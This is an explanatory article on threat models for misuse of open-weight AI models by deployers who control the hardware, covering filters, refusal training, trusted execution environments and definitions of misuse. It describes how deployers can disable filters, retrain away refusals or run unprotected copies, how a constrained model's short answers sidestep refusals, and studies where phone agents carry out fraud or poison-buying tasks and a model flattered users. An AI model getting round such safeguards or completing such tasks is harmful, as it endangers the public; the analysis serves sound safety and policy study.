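# Misuse of open-weight AI models by deployers who control the hardware: threat models

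## Open weights, deployers and threat models

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most people instead use AI through a website or app, where a company runs the model on machines it controls and can filter, record or cut off what they do. A hospital, a software firm or a hobbyist can run an open-weight model on hardware they control, and the company that trained it sees nothing of what they do with it. This changes the problem of misuse, because the party who runs the model, and who would ordinarily enforce the rules on everyone else, may also be the party who wants to break them.

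### Weights, and what it means to open them

A language model is a very large calculation. It takes in text as numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a score for every possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by at each step. Training sets them through small adjustments over an enormous body of text, and the final weights hold what the model has learned. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, and it produces nothing useful without the weights. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition similarly defines weights as the learned values that allow a model's architecture to turn an input into an output.

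OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, the larger of which has 116.8 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common format, the parameters would take up about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits each, which reduced the file to about 65 gigabytes, small enough for a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. A deployer can download the larger model without repeating the 2.1 million hours of processor time used to train it.

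Other open-weight models are far larger. Sizes range from under a billion parameters to nearly three trillion, according to Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, put the cost of the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, at $200,000 or more, not including servers and electricity. They distinguish availability from access because a model can be free for anyone to download but unusable for people who cannot buy or rent the hardware.

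"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Hardly any prominent release meets this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe. Some licences are also too restrictive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's Llama models, which come with restrictive conditions and without training code.

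The missing training data matters little for misuse. Someone who wants to run or alter a model needs the weights and the code that runs them. The training data would help them rebuild the model from scratch, which is more expensive. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) likewise treat the weights as the most important component for governance, because they are the key to repurposing a model.

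Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats the point at which the weights become downloadable as decisive. After that point, the developer can no longer update filters, monitor usage, revoke access or shut the model down.

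*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A distribution platform can remove a model's files, which deters casual misusers, but copies already on private disks remain.

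Open-weight models are not much weaker than closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open-weight release on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 93 days behind on that date, and the strongest American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A general index can hide differences between fields, and Barry reports a longer lag on computer security tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

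Use of open-weight models is also growing. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests to many different models, and Gillin cites company figures showing that the open-weight share of that traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These figures exclude models run on private machines, the case that matters most here, because requests to those models don't pass through the gateway.

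### Developer, deployer, host and end user

Any running model involves four roles. The developer trains the model and releases or licenses its weights. The deployer puts it into operation and decides which standing instructions precede each conversation (the "system prompt"), which filters are on, and who may log in. The host owns the machine the model runs on. The end user types the requests.

With a hosted chatbot, one company is typically both developer and deployer, runs the model on machines it owns or rents under contract, and doesn't know only the end user. With open weights, these roles can be split among different parties or combined in other ways. A hospital that runs a downloaded model in its own server room is the deployer and host, its doctors are the end users, and the developer may not know that the hospital uses the model. If the hospital rents a machine from a cloud company,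 the cloud company is the host. A hobbyist who runs a model on a home computer is the deployer, host and end user.

Hosting terms vary across the literature. Solaiman and colleagues use "local hosting" for a model run on independent local hardware, "self-hosting" for one the deployer runs on either local hardware or a rented cloud machine, and "managed hosting" for one whose infrastructure another organisation manages. They describe locally hosted models as harder or impossible to monitor. Rented and owned machines also differ in how much control they give the deployer.

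The EU's AI Act defines the roles differently again. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition of deployer excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity, such as a hobbyist, but an account of misuse has to include these users.

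### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what a defence protects, from whom, and under what conditions. The idea comes from computer security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing the defences of machine-learning systems, treats the threat model as an integral part of the defence because claims about the defence can't be falsified without one. For example, "this filter stops misuse" can't be tested until the adversary's abilities are specified. An experiment could support or refute the claim if the adversary can only type requests, but the claim is clearly false if the adversary can delete the filter.

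That guide names three things to specify about an adversary: goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the misuse of AI models a slightly finer division is useful, with six parts:

- the asset, meaning the thing or the people the defence protects;
- the adversary, meaning the party it protects them from;
- access, meaning which parts of the system the adversary can reach;
- resources, meaning the skill, money, time and equipment the adversary can bring;
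- the goal, meaning what the adversary is trying to get;
- the defences that stand in the way.

Access is easily confused with resources. A teenager and a state laboratory that download the same file have identical access but very different prospects of doing anything dangerous with it. Zhang breaks resources down into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. He argues that risk assessments before release routinely leave assumptions about these attributes unstated or specify them inconsistently. This matters more with open weights, because the developer has to anticipate the adversary before release and cannot correct the release afterwards.

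The table lists the six parts for two cases. An "excluded function" is an ability the model has but the deployment should not offer.

| Part | Hosted chatbot | Open-weight model on a company's own server |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | People whom harmful outputs could hurt | The same people, and any agreed limits on what the model may do |
| Adversary | An end user | The company, or the staff who administer the server |
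| Access | Text in, text out | The weights, the surrounding software, the logs and the machine |
| Resources | An account, patience, some ingenuity | The company's computing power, technical staff and budget |
| Goal | An answer that the service blocks | A harmful output, or use of an excluded function such as writing code |
| Defences | Filters, logging, account bans, refusal training | Whatever the weights contain, and legal terms; filters only while the company leaves them on |

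On the company's server, the adversary operates most of the defences, whereas someone else operates them in the chatbot's case. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025), which proposes locking parts of a model by encryption, makes this assumption in its threat model. The adversary is the deployer, who has full "white-box" access and so can inspect every part of the local model. This deployer may have permission for some tasks or for none, and wants either to perform unauthorised tasks or to extract private training data from the model's outputs.

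A threat model makes assumptions about the party one wants protection from, so it doesn't imply that most companies with their own servers misuse models. Several threat models can apply within the same company. An employee who has a chat window but no administrator's password is in much the same position as the user of a hosted chatbot, even if the server is on site, because the company can filter and log what that employee does.

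### Where safeguards sit

There are four kinds of safeguards against misuse. External safeguards are in the software or service around the weights, such as filters, system prompts, logs and account bans. Behavioural safeguards train the model to refuse requests it is still able to fulfil. Capability safeguards leave the model without the ability to fulfil them, or without usable access to that ability, for instance because the developer removed hazardous texts before training. Legal terms are promises in a licence or usage policy that work through courts, contracts and reputation.

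The gpt-oss release combines several of these. OpenAI filtered harmful content from the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, trained the models to refuse a wide range of requests, and published them with a usage policy alongside the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It left the external layer largely to others, writing that deployers will in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products. It called the accompanying document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems.

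One can also sort safeguards by stage, as Bengio and colleagues do: those that developers apply while making a model, those that operate during use, and tools for tracing models and their outputs afterwards. This suits a developer planning a release, but it groups data filtering with refusal training, which are quite different obstacles for a deployer who has the weights. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by separating limits on a task from limits on a capability. A model that refuses to write malicious code could still write it, while no rewording of the request will get a working program from a model that cannot write code. Experiments are needed to show how well either kind of limit lasts once a deployer controls the model.

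### Three neighbouring problems

"Misuse" also refers to jailbreaking, which means tricking a hosted model with cunning prompts. A jailbreaker can only send the model text, and the company hosting it can record the attempt, fix the weakness and close the account. A deployer who holds the weights can use other methods as well as the same prompts, and no one is monitoring what they do.

Guarding secret weights against theft is a different problem from preventing misuse of open weights, but a thief who succeeds is in much the same position as the deployer of an open-weight model. The stolen model is probably stronger, and its developer never prepared it for release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, although they judged that current security might not hold against the most capable attackers.

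The third related threat is misalignment, in which a model acts against the wishes of everyone involved, including its deployer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes it from misuse, mistakes and "structural" risks because each needs different remedies. The paper's strategy for misalignment begins with good oversight of the model. Its strategy for misuse is to test whether a model is capable of causing harm and, if so, to add security measures and deployment safeguards, although those safeguards depend on a deployer who wants them to work.

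Without that deployer, two questions arise: what still constrains a party who owns the machine once every protection that depends on their cooperation is gone, and what "misuse" should mean in that setting. Misuse usually means producing harmful output, but Wang and colleagues extend it to any use of a function that the deployer isn't authorised to use. In their example, a hospital needs a model only for medical diagnosis, and the deployment should strictly limit code writing. If the hospital has the model write a short script to tidy up its staff rota, it has misused the model under the wider definition, even though it has harmed nobody.

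## What control of the hardware gives a deployer

Owning a machine is different from controlling the model on it. A phone's owner may be unable to change the model that its maker installed, while a company that rents a server by the hour can change any of the weights of the model it runs there. For misuse, it matters who can observe what a model does, change it, stop a single deployment of it, or recall it from everyone who has a copy.

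### Six grades of control

With hosted access, the developer runs the model and customers send it text. With a fine-tuning service, the customer also uploads training examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model on them and runs it on its own machines. This lets the customer change the model without holding its weights. Customers can abuse such a service to weaken a model's refusals. However, Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal for matching access to capability, that the provider can detect the abuse and revoke access.

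When a deployer runs open weights on a rented machine, the developer is no longer involved, but the host still is. The host knows the customer's name, their payments and how heavily the machine is used. It can end the rental, but the deployer can take the same file to another host. A deployer who uses their own server has no separate host. Disconnecting that server from the network mainly changes what outsiders can see. A connected server produces traffic, and a careless deployer may leave it open to strangers. If there is no network link, the weights are brought in on a disk, and an outsider would have to enter the building to observe the server.

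The last grade is a sealed device, such as a phone or a household appliance whose maker chose the model and locked the software. The owner has the hardware but little control over the model.

| Arrangement | Who can observe use | Who can change the model | Who can stop it | Who can recall it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Fine-tuning service | Developer | Developer, and the customer through uploaded examples | Developer | Developer |
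| Open weights on a rented machine | Deployer; the host sees the account and the machine's workload | Deployer | Deployer or host | Nobody |
| Deployer's own server | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Nobody |
| Own server, no network link | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Nobody |
| Sealed device | Maker, if the device reports back | Maker, through updates | Owner, by switching it off; maker, through updates | Maker, on devices that still connect |

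A developer can't monitor, update, revoke or shut down a downloaded copy of its model. Toh and Jain note that it also can't limit the copy's rate of use or investigate abuse. Most of these powers depend on monitoring, because a developer can't ban a customer for abuse it never saw, and may not learn that a safeguard needs repair if it can't see how the model is used.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest two substitutes in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. One is to watch for abuse of comparable hosted models, and the other is to inspect the altered copies that people post publicly. Tse and colleagues accept that this leaves a gap, because neither method would reveal a deployer who alters a model and keeps it private.

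A corrected version of an open-weight model helps only where deployers choose to install it, and a deployer who is exploiting the flaw has no reason to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to find when a provider is monitoring the search.

### The enforcement argument

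The argument that external safeguards fail against a deployer who controls the machine has three premises:

1. An external safeguard works only while something enforces it.
2. On a machine that the deployer controls, the deployer runs whatever does the enforcing.
3. Nobody else can make the deployer keep it running.

External safeguards therefore bind only the deployers who consent to them. Tse and colleagues apply this reasoning to three standard measures for models of moderate risk: customer identity checks, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. All three require the developer to control the interface between users and the model, and the developer gives up that control by releasing the weights.

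A filter is usually a separate program from the main model, often a small model trained to recognise harmful text. The surrounding software sends the user's request to the filter first, and passes it to the main model only if the filter classifies it as acceptable. It may check the answer in the same way. If the software skips the filter, the main model receives the request as usual, because nothing in its weights depends on the filter having run. Logs and account bans also depend on steps outside the model, since logs deter misuse only if someone reads them and bans need a login system to enforce them.

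A deployer who controls the hardware can switch off external safeguards, which run as separate programs. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so the same calculation produces refusals and all other answers. A model that never learned a dangerous skill also needs no separate program to block that skill. A deployer can still attack both of these safeguards by altering the weights, but that takes some data, computation and skill. Courts, which the deployer doesn't control, enforce legal terms, but they have difficulty getting evidence because the deployer holds the only records of what the model did.

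The second premise is almost entirely true of external safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe filters as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, and for that reason leave them out of their list of safeguards with distinct value for open weights. The premise is less accurate when the deployer is an organisation, as it often is, rather than one person, because a filter that management imposes still restricts staff who don't have an administrator's password.

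Filters are still useful when deployers consent to them, and many do because they fear embarrassment or lawsuits or don't want to produce harmful text. Tse and colleagues recommend releasing filters alongside the weights for such deployers, since filters prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated misusers and give other developers something to build on. A regulator or a large customer can also press a reluctant deployer to consent, although the deployer could agree and then secretly turn the filter off.

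The third premise is the most open to dispute. Someone else might be able to constrain the deployer if the model needs a machine the deployer can't afford to own. Or the machine might contain a part that even its owner can't control.

### Large models and the leverage of hosts

How much hardware a model needs depends mostly on how much memory it takes up. In bytes, this is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take 500 gigabytes. Accelerators, the specialised processors that run large models, commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights alone require seven of them.

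The model also needs working memory while it runs. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that this raises the total to around 20% more than the weights alone. That makes 600 gigabytes, or eight accelerators. Long documents need still more memory, and Solaiman and colleagues calculate that Llama 3.1 405B takes a further 123 gigabytes at its maximum text length. Their $200,000 estimate for that model also reflects eight 80-gigabyte H100s at about $25,000 each in early 2025.

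The table applies the same sum, with the 20% allowance, to several open-weight models.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | With working memory | 80 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 billion | 7 GB | 8 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 16 GB | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 338 GB | 405 GB | 6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 600 GB | 8 |
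| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 1,680 GB | 21 |

The developers' guidance fits these estimates. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* page lists a single server of H100s or A100s as sufficient at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the weights would not fit on eight 80-gigabyte cards, and the page specifies newer chips with more memory. Mistral Large 4 came out in October 2026, and its compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 processors, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each of those processors has more than twice the memory of an 80-gigabyte card. The largest model in the table, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, needs several servers of 80-gigabyte cards.

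Mistral Large 4 can't run on a small machine, even though it uses only 52 billion of its parameters at a time. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out accelerators, explains that the model uses different parameters from one moment to the next, so all of them have to be in memory. A deployer can keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than an accelerator's but much slower. That may be good enough for someone who wants a few answers, but not for someone running a large fraud.

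Hosts have no leverage at the other end of the table, where the models are small enough for deployers to run on their own equipment. Qwen3.8-27B fits on one accelerator even at 16 bits per parameter, and at 4 bits it fits on a good gaming card. It is also popular, with more than 13,000 likes in its first month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to a count cited on AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page, a news digest. A small firm with its own equipment could also run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor.

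The cost objection is therefore partly right for the largest models. Tse and colleagues accept that frontier models take so much computing power and expertise to run and adapt that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. They also assume that a skilled developer working alone can obtain one server, which is just enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. Altering such a model is harder than running it. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory needed to fully retrain Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 terabytes, four times what its weights take up at full precision. But only one team needs to do this, because it can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for others to download and run.

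A deployer who rents a machine is subject to the host's customer checks, many of which, in late 2026, concern export control. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will serve a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, defines these as companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far more than the eight a customer might rent to run a trillion-parameter model.

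Companies are tightening their own checks in response. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool to combat chip smuggling and diversion. One host, Bitdeer AI Cloud, has blocked internet traffic from the embargoed countries and strengthened identity reviews for all customers, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules*.

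These measures cover who is renting, from where and on what scale. A host can use them to justify refusing a customer, and an identity check records a name that investigators can look up later. They don't show the host whether the model is summarising contracts or writing phishing emails. A fraudster with a plausible company and a modest order would pass most of them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governance should move from models to hardware, because weights spread as easily as encryption software, while chips are physical objects that governments can trace. It also proposes protections against political abuse, including approval by several countries before anyone activates a restriction, public logs of each action, and expiry dates. Such a scheme could give hosts and chip makers a larger part in enforcement, but it would do little about a 27-billion-parameter model on a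 gaming card that someone already owns.

### Trusted execution environments

The other challenge to the third premise is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine. A deployer who owns the hardware might still be unable to remove a filter that runs inside one. This would depend on two mechanisms, isolation and attestation.

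Isolation keeps the rest of the machine out. TrustZone, a design by the chip company Arm that is common in phones, does this in four steps:

1. The processor switches between a secure and a non-secure state. Apps and the ordinary operating system run in the non-secure state.
2. A memory controller sets aside certain regions of memory and blocks all access to them from the non-secure state.
3. A second controller does the same for devices attached to the processor, such as an AI accelerator.
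4. Ordinary software that needs something from the secure side makes a special call to a small monitor program, which manages the switch.

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses TrustZone to run language models on a small computer board with a phone-type chip. The model is stored encrypted. When the user sends a prompt, TrustZone's secure side borrows memory from the ordinary side, loads the weights, decrypts them there and computes the answer. A naive version of this process adds 11.6 seconds before an eight-billion-parameter model can start work. TZ-LLM hides much of the delay by loading later parts of the model while it computes with earlier ones. On average, it generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly than a similarly optimised system without the protection.

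Attestation lets a distant party check what is running inside the protected area. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the protected area starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code loaded into it.
3. The distant party sends a fresh random number. The chip signs the fingerprint together with that number, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
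4. The distant party checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and the fingerprint against the code it expected.
5. If both match, it hands over whatever it was holding back, such as private data or a key that decrypts the weights.

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts attestation to the sealed device by having the protected area do the checking. Before sale, the maker adds a hidden signature, or watermark, to the model's layers. Once the device is in use, a timer in the protected area regularly triggers a check of a few randomly chosen layers. The protected area runs stored test inputs through them and tries to read the signature from the results. If any part of the signature is missing, the device resets.

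The random choice means that someone who alters only a few layers may escape for a while. If a model has *M* layers, of which an attacker has altered *t*, and each check samples *k*, the chance of escaping *r* checks is

(C(*M* − *t*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*))^*r*

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 32 layers and four sampled each time, an attacker who altered one layer would escape a single check with a probability of 87.5%, but 20 checks in a row with a probability of only about 7%. Someone who replaced the whole model would fail the first check.

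How useful these systems are against misuse depends on which attackers they are designed to stop. TZ-LLM is designed to keep the phone's user, its apps and its ordinary operating system from copying the weights. AttestLLM is designed to guard against resellers and others in the supply chain who might install an unapproved model. It assumes the operating system is secure, so its threat model excludes an owner who can modify that system.

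Threat models for data centres usually treat the host as the hostile party. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the cloud company, its administrators or its other customers may try to steal data or weights or interfere with results. It reports that Nvidia's H100 processors lost 4% to 8% of their throughput with protection against these attacks turned on, a small enough loss for ordinary business use. This protection benefits a hospital that keeps patient records on a rented machine, but it also makes misuse harder for the host to detect, because it removes what little ability the host had to look inside the machine.

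None of the three designs restricts what an approved model does for the person using it. The owner of a phone running TZ-LLM can't copy the weights but can type any request, and the secure side will compute the answer. AttestLLM does restrict which model runs on the device, so it would stop a buyer from swapping in a copy altered to remove refusals, provided the operating system was intact.

A developer could also put a filter in the protected area with the model, so that every request had to pass through it to reach the weights. The developer would release the decryption key only if attestation showed that the filter was present and unaltered. With an open-weight model, however, the deployer doesn't need the key, because they can download an ordinary copy of the same weights and run it outside the protected area without the filter. Attestation can still help a willing deployer prove to a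 regulator or a customer that a filter is running on a particular machine, but it doesn't show what is running on any other machines the deployer may have.

Isolation also has limits when the adversary owns the hardware. TZ-LLM excludes physical attacks from its threat model, partly because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments, and both companies responded that their products aren't meant to resist such attacks. A cloud company can keep intruders away from its servers, but a deployer with a private server already has physical access.

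### Secret weights on a customer's premises

Some developers install models on customers' machines without publishing the weights. Mistral kept the weights of Medium 3 closed when it released the model in May 2025, but let customers run it on their own equipment with four or more accelerators (Willison, 2025, *Medium is the new large*). The customer's server may look the same as one running an open-weight model, and the developer may be equally unable to see the requests.

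The developer is still in a much stronger position. It chooses its customers, knows their names and can refuse to supply the next version to one that breaks the contract. It can also encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. This makes sense while no open copy of the weights exists. The customer then owns the machine but can't remove the filter without losing the model, so the third premise of the enforcement argument fails.

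This protection lasts only while the weights stay secret. A customer who physically controls the server may be able to extract them, and anyone who obtained a leaked copy would be in the same position as an open-weight deployer. The enforcement argument therefore depends on the deployer both controlling the machine and having weights that run without anyone's permission. An open-weight release gives everyone such weights, including people the developer would never have accepted as customers.

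## What counts as misuse

Whether a safeguard has worked depends on what its designers wanted to prevent. A lock that blocks a hospital's staff-scheduling script has prevented misuse under one definition but only disrupted routine office work under another. Researchers, legislators and developers use at least five definitions of misuse.

### Five definitions

A use of a model is misuse if:

1. the output falls into a category on a list of prohibited content;
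2. someone is pursuing serious harm to others, and the model makes them more likely to succeed than their other means would;
3. the use departs from the purpose that the system's provider specified;
4. the use draws on a function that the deployer has no permission to use;
5. the use breaks a term of the licence that came with the model.

Lists of harmful uses suit experiments because a program can check thousands of outputs against them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, uses a language model to score responses from 1 to 5 against OpenAI's list of disallowed uses. That list includes both malware and tailored legal or financial advice that no qualified person has reviewed. *LLM Harms* (2025), a taxonomy drawn from published studies, puts help with academic dishonesty in the same group as fraud and extremist content. Because these lists mix grave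 harms with matters of professional regulation and school discipline, a count of "harmful" outputs means little unless the reader knows what is on the list.

The harm definition looks at what the model contributes. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define misuse as using models to advance an illegal or unethical task, and measure the model's contribution as "misuse uplift":

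Δ = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

Here *r*(attack) is the share of malicious tasks that an attacker completes with a strong, guarded model, and *r*(weak) is the share that a weaker, unguarded model completes when asked directly. If the weak model completes 10 tasks out of 50 and the attacker completes 25 with the strong one, the uplift is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards institute, is narrower, covering deliberate harm to public safety or national security and only the risk that a model adds to what existed before. Both versions require a comparison with the misuser's alternatives, which is hard to make for any one person.

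The purpose definition comes from product law. Article 3 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text, defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions given in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from this purpose in a way one could predict from how people behave or how the system interacts with others. Neither definition mentions malice or harm. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not change either definition, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

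The idea of misuse as repurposing is older than the Act. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, its researchers wrote that malicious uses are hard to anticipate because they often involve repurposing a model for an environment or purpose its makers never intended.

Open weights complicate a definition of misuse based on intended purpose. Under the Act, an intended purpose belongs to a system, and downloaded weights are only one component of a system. A deployer who builds a system around them and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider, even if nobody else uses it, and therefore writes the description of its intended purpose.

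Wang and colleagues use the authorisation definition for SECNEURON, their encryption lock. They divide functions into tasks according to the data each was learned from, so a permission covers something as broad as "code" or "stories". The definition also requires someone to grant permissions. In their design that is the developer, but the developer of a model under a fully permissive licence has already permitted everything.

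Defining misuse as a breach of the licence has the same weakness. An open-source licence permits use for any purpose, so no use counts as misuse under this definition, however much harm it does.

### The same cases under each definition

The table applies the five definitions to the same cases. Each model runs on hardware that the deployer controls. Authorisation is a list of tasks, as in SECNEURON. The licence forbids only crime and training competing models on outputs. The ministry has built its own system around downloaded weights, in a country where sorting citizens by loyalty is legal. The other systems came with instructions that describe an ordinary, lawful use.

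| Case | Prohibited content | Help towards serious harm | Outside intended purpose | Beyond authorisation | Breach of licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee uses a firm's help-desk model for a child's homework | Depends on the list | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A ministry uses a model to sort citizens' messages by loyalty | No | Yes, if officials act on the labels | No | No | No |
| A company drafts contracts with a model, then trains a rival product on the drafts | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
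| An agent buys ingredients for a poison on plain instructions | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone splits a weapons project into harmless-looking questions | No | Yes, if the answers add something | Yes, taken as a whole | No | Yes |

None of the five cases gets the same verdict under every definition. The homework is misuse only under the definitions that rest on someone's stated limits. The company's model is meant for drafting contracts, so only the licence clearly forbids the later use of the drafts. The loss from that use falls on the developer's business.

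The ministry's case is probably the most serious of the five for the public, yet it is not misuse under four of the definitions. The output is a single word such as "disloyal", which is on no list of prohibited content. The ministry provides its own system and set the system's purpose, so this use matches the intended purpose. Sorting messages by loyalty is the same task as sorting them by subject, so a permission to classify messages covers both. Even in Europe, the Act might not apply to the ministry, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the Eduverse text shows.

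Authorisation by task fails in a similar way for the shopping agent and the weapons project. A shopping agent is meant to order goods and a laboratory assistant is meant to answer chemistry questions, so both misuses can fall within the authorised task. A stricter permission could cover only lawful goods, but someone other than the deployer would then have to judge each order.

### Harm without a harmful text

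A list of prohibited outputs does not cover all misuse, because the harm is not always in the text. A misuser may want only a judgement or an action from the model, or many small answers that are harmful in combination.

*Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a commercial model, Jev, that cannot write free text. Jev can only pick from a fixed set of options, give the probability that the answer to a question is yes, or place something on a scale. The paper argues that such answers can still guide violence, cyber abuse or fraud, because someone can ask whether a plan is feasible or which of two plans is more likely to succeed. In one test, Jev's short answers yielded ten facts about groups of people, such as the number with a certain disease, that GPT-6 declined to give when asked directly. All ten facts came from public sources, so the test shows a way around a refusal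 more than a new danger.

With adjusted thresholds, Jev also recognised jailbreaks, harmful content and planted instructions with 87% to 99% accuracy. The ministry would need much the same capability to sort messages by loyalty, so a rule against it would also prevent moderators from using it. Deployers can't download Jev, and NanoJev, a small open system of the same kind, separated true statements from invented ones with only 64% accuracy, compared with Jev's 97.5%. But ordinary open-weight language models can also classify text, so the ministry would not have to rely on a system as weak as NanoJev.

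*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can be misused while correctly following its user's instructions, so safeguards have to address what it is used for as well as how well it obeys. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of misuse with agents that operate a phone by reading the screen, tapping and typing. They counted an instruction as misuse if and only if the outcome of carrying it out would violate a regulation.

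The researchers started from 6 laws and regulations and 34 published sources on real violations. They used these to write 144 tasks by hand, then used a language model to produce variations across 27 commercial apps and kept 1,381 after review. They measured refusals at the first step on all 1,381, checked step-by-step performance on 144 recorded sequences, and ran 50 tasks on a physical phone with five models. During the phone runs, a person approved every action and blocked the final harmful one, such as pressing "send". The researchers wrote the instructions in plain language and did not try to trick the model.

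| Model | Weights | Completed, of 50 phone tasks | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | Open | 96% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 86% | 14% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Open | 78% | 0% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | Closed | 78% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | Closed | 6% | 76% |

The open-weight results matter most here because the study's threat model includes an adversary who runs the model locally and controls its weights, instructions and outputs. AutoGLM-Phone and GUI-Owl did not refuse any tasks in the study, so this adversary would not have needed to remove refusals from either model. GUI-Owl runs on one consumer graphics card and averaged 58 seconds per task, while a person doing the phone tasks by hand took 78 seconds.

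Refusal training that works on text may not carry over to actions. GUI-Owl identified 68.8% of harmful instructions when Sun and colleagues asked whether they were harmful, but it refused none of them when given them as tasks. Closed models tended to refuse overt abuse more often than fraud. Gemini, for example, refused 7.2% of harassment tasks at the first step and 1.4% of fraud tasks, probably because a fraudulent message on a phone looks like any other message. GPT-5.4's results show that a developer can train a model to refuse many of these tasks.

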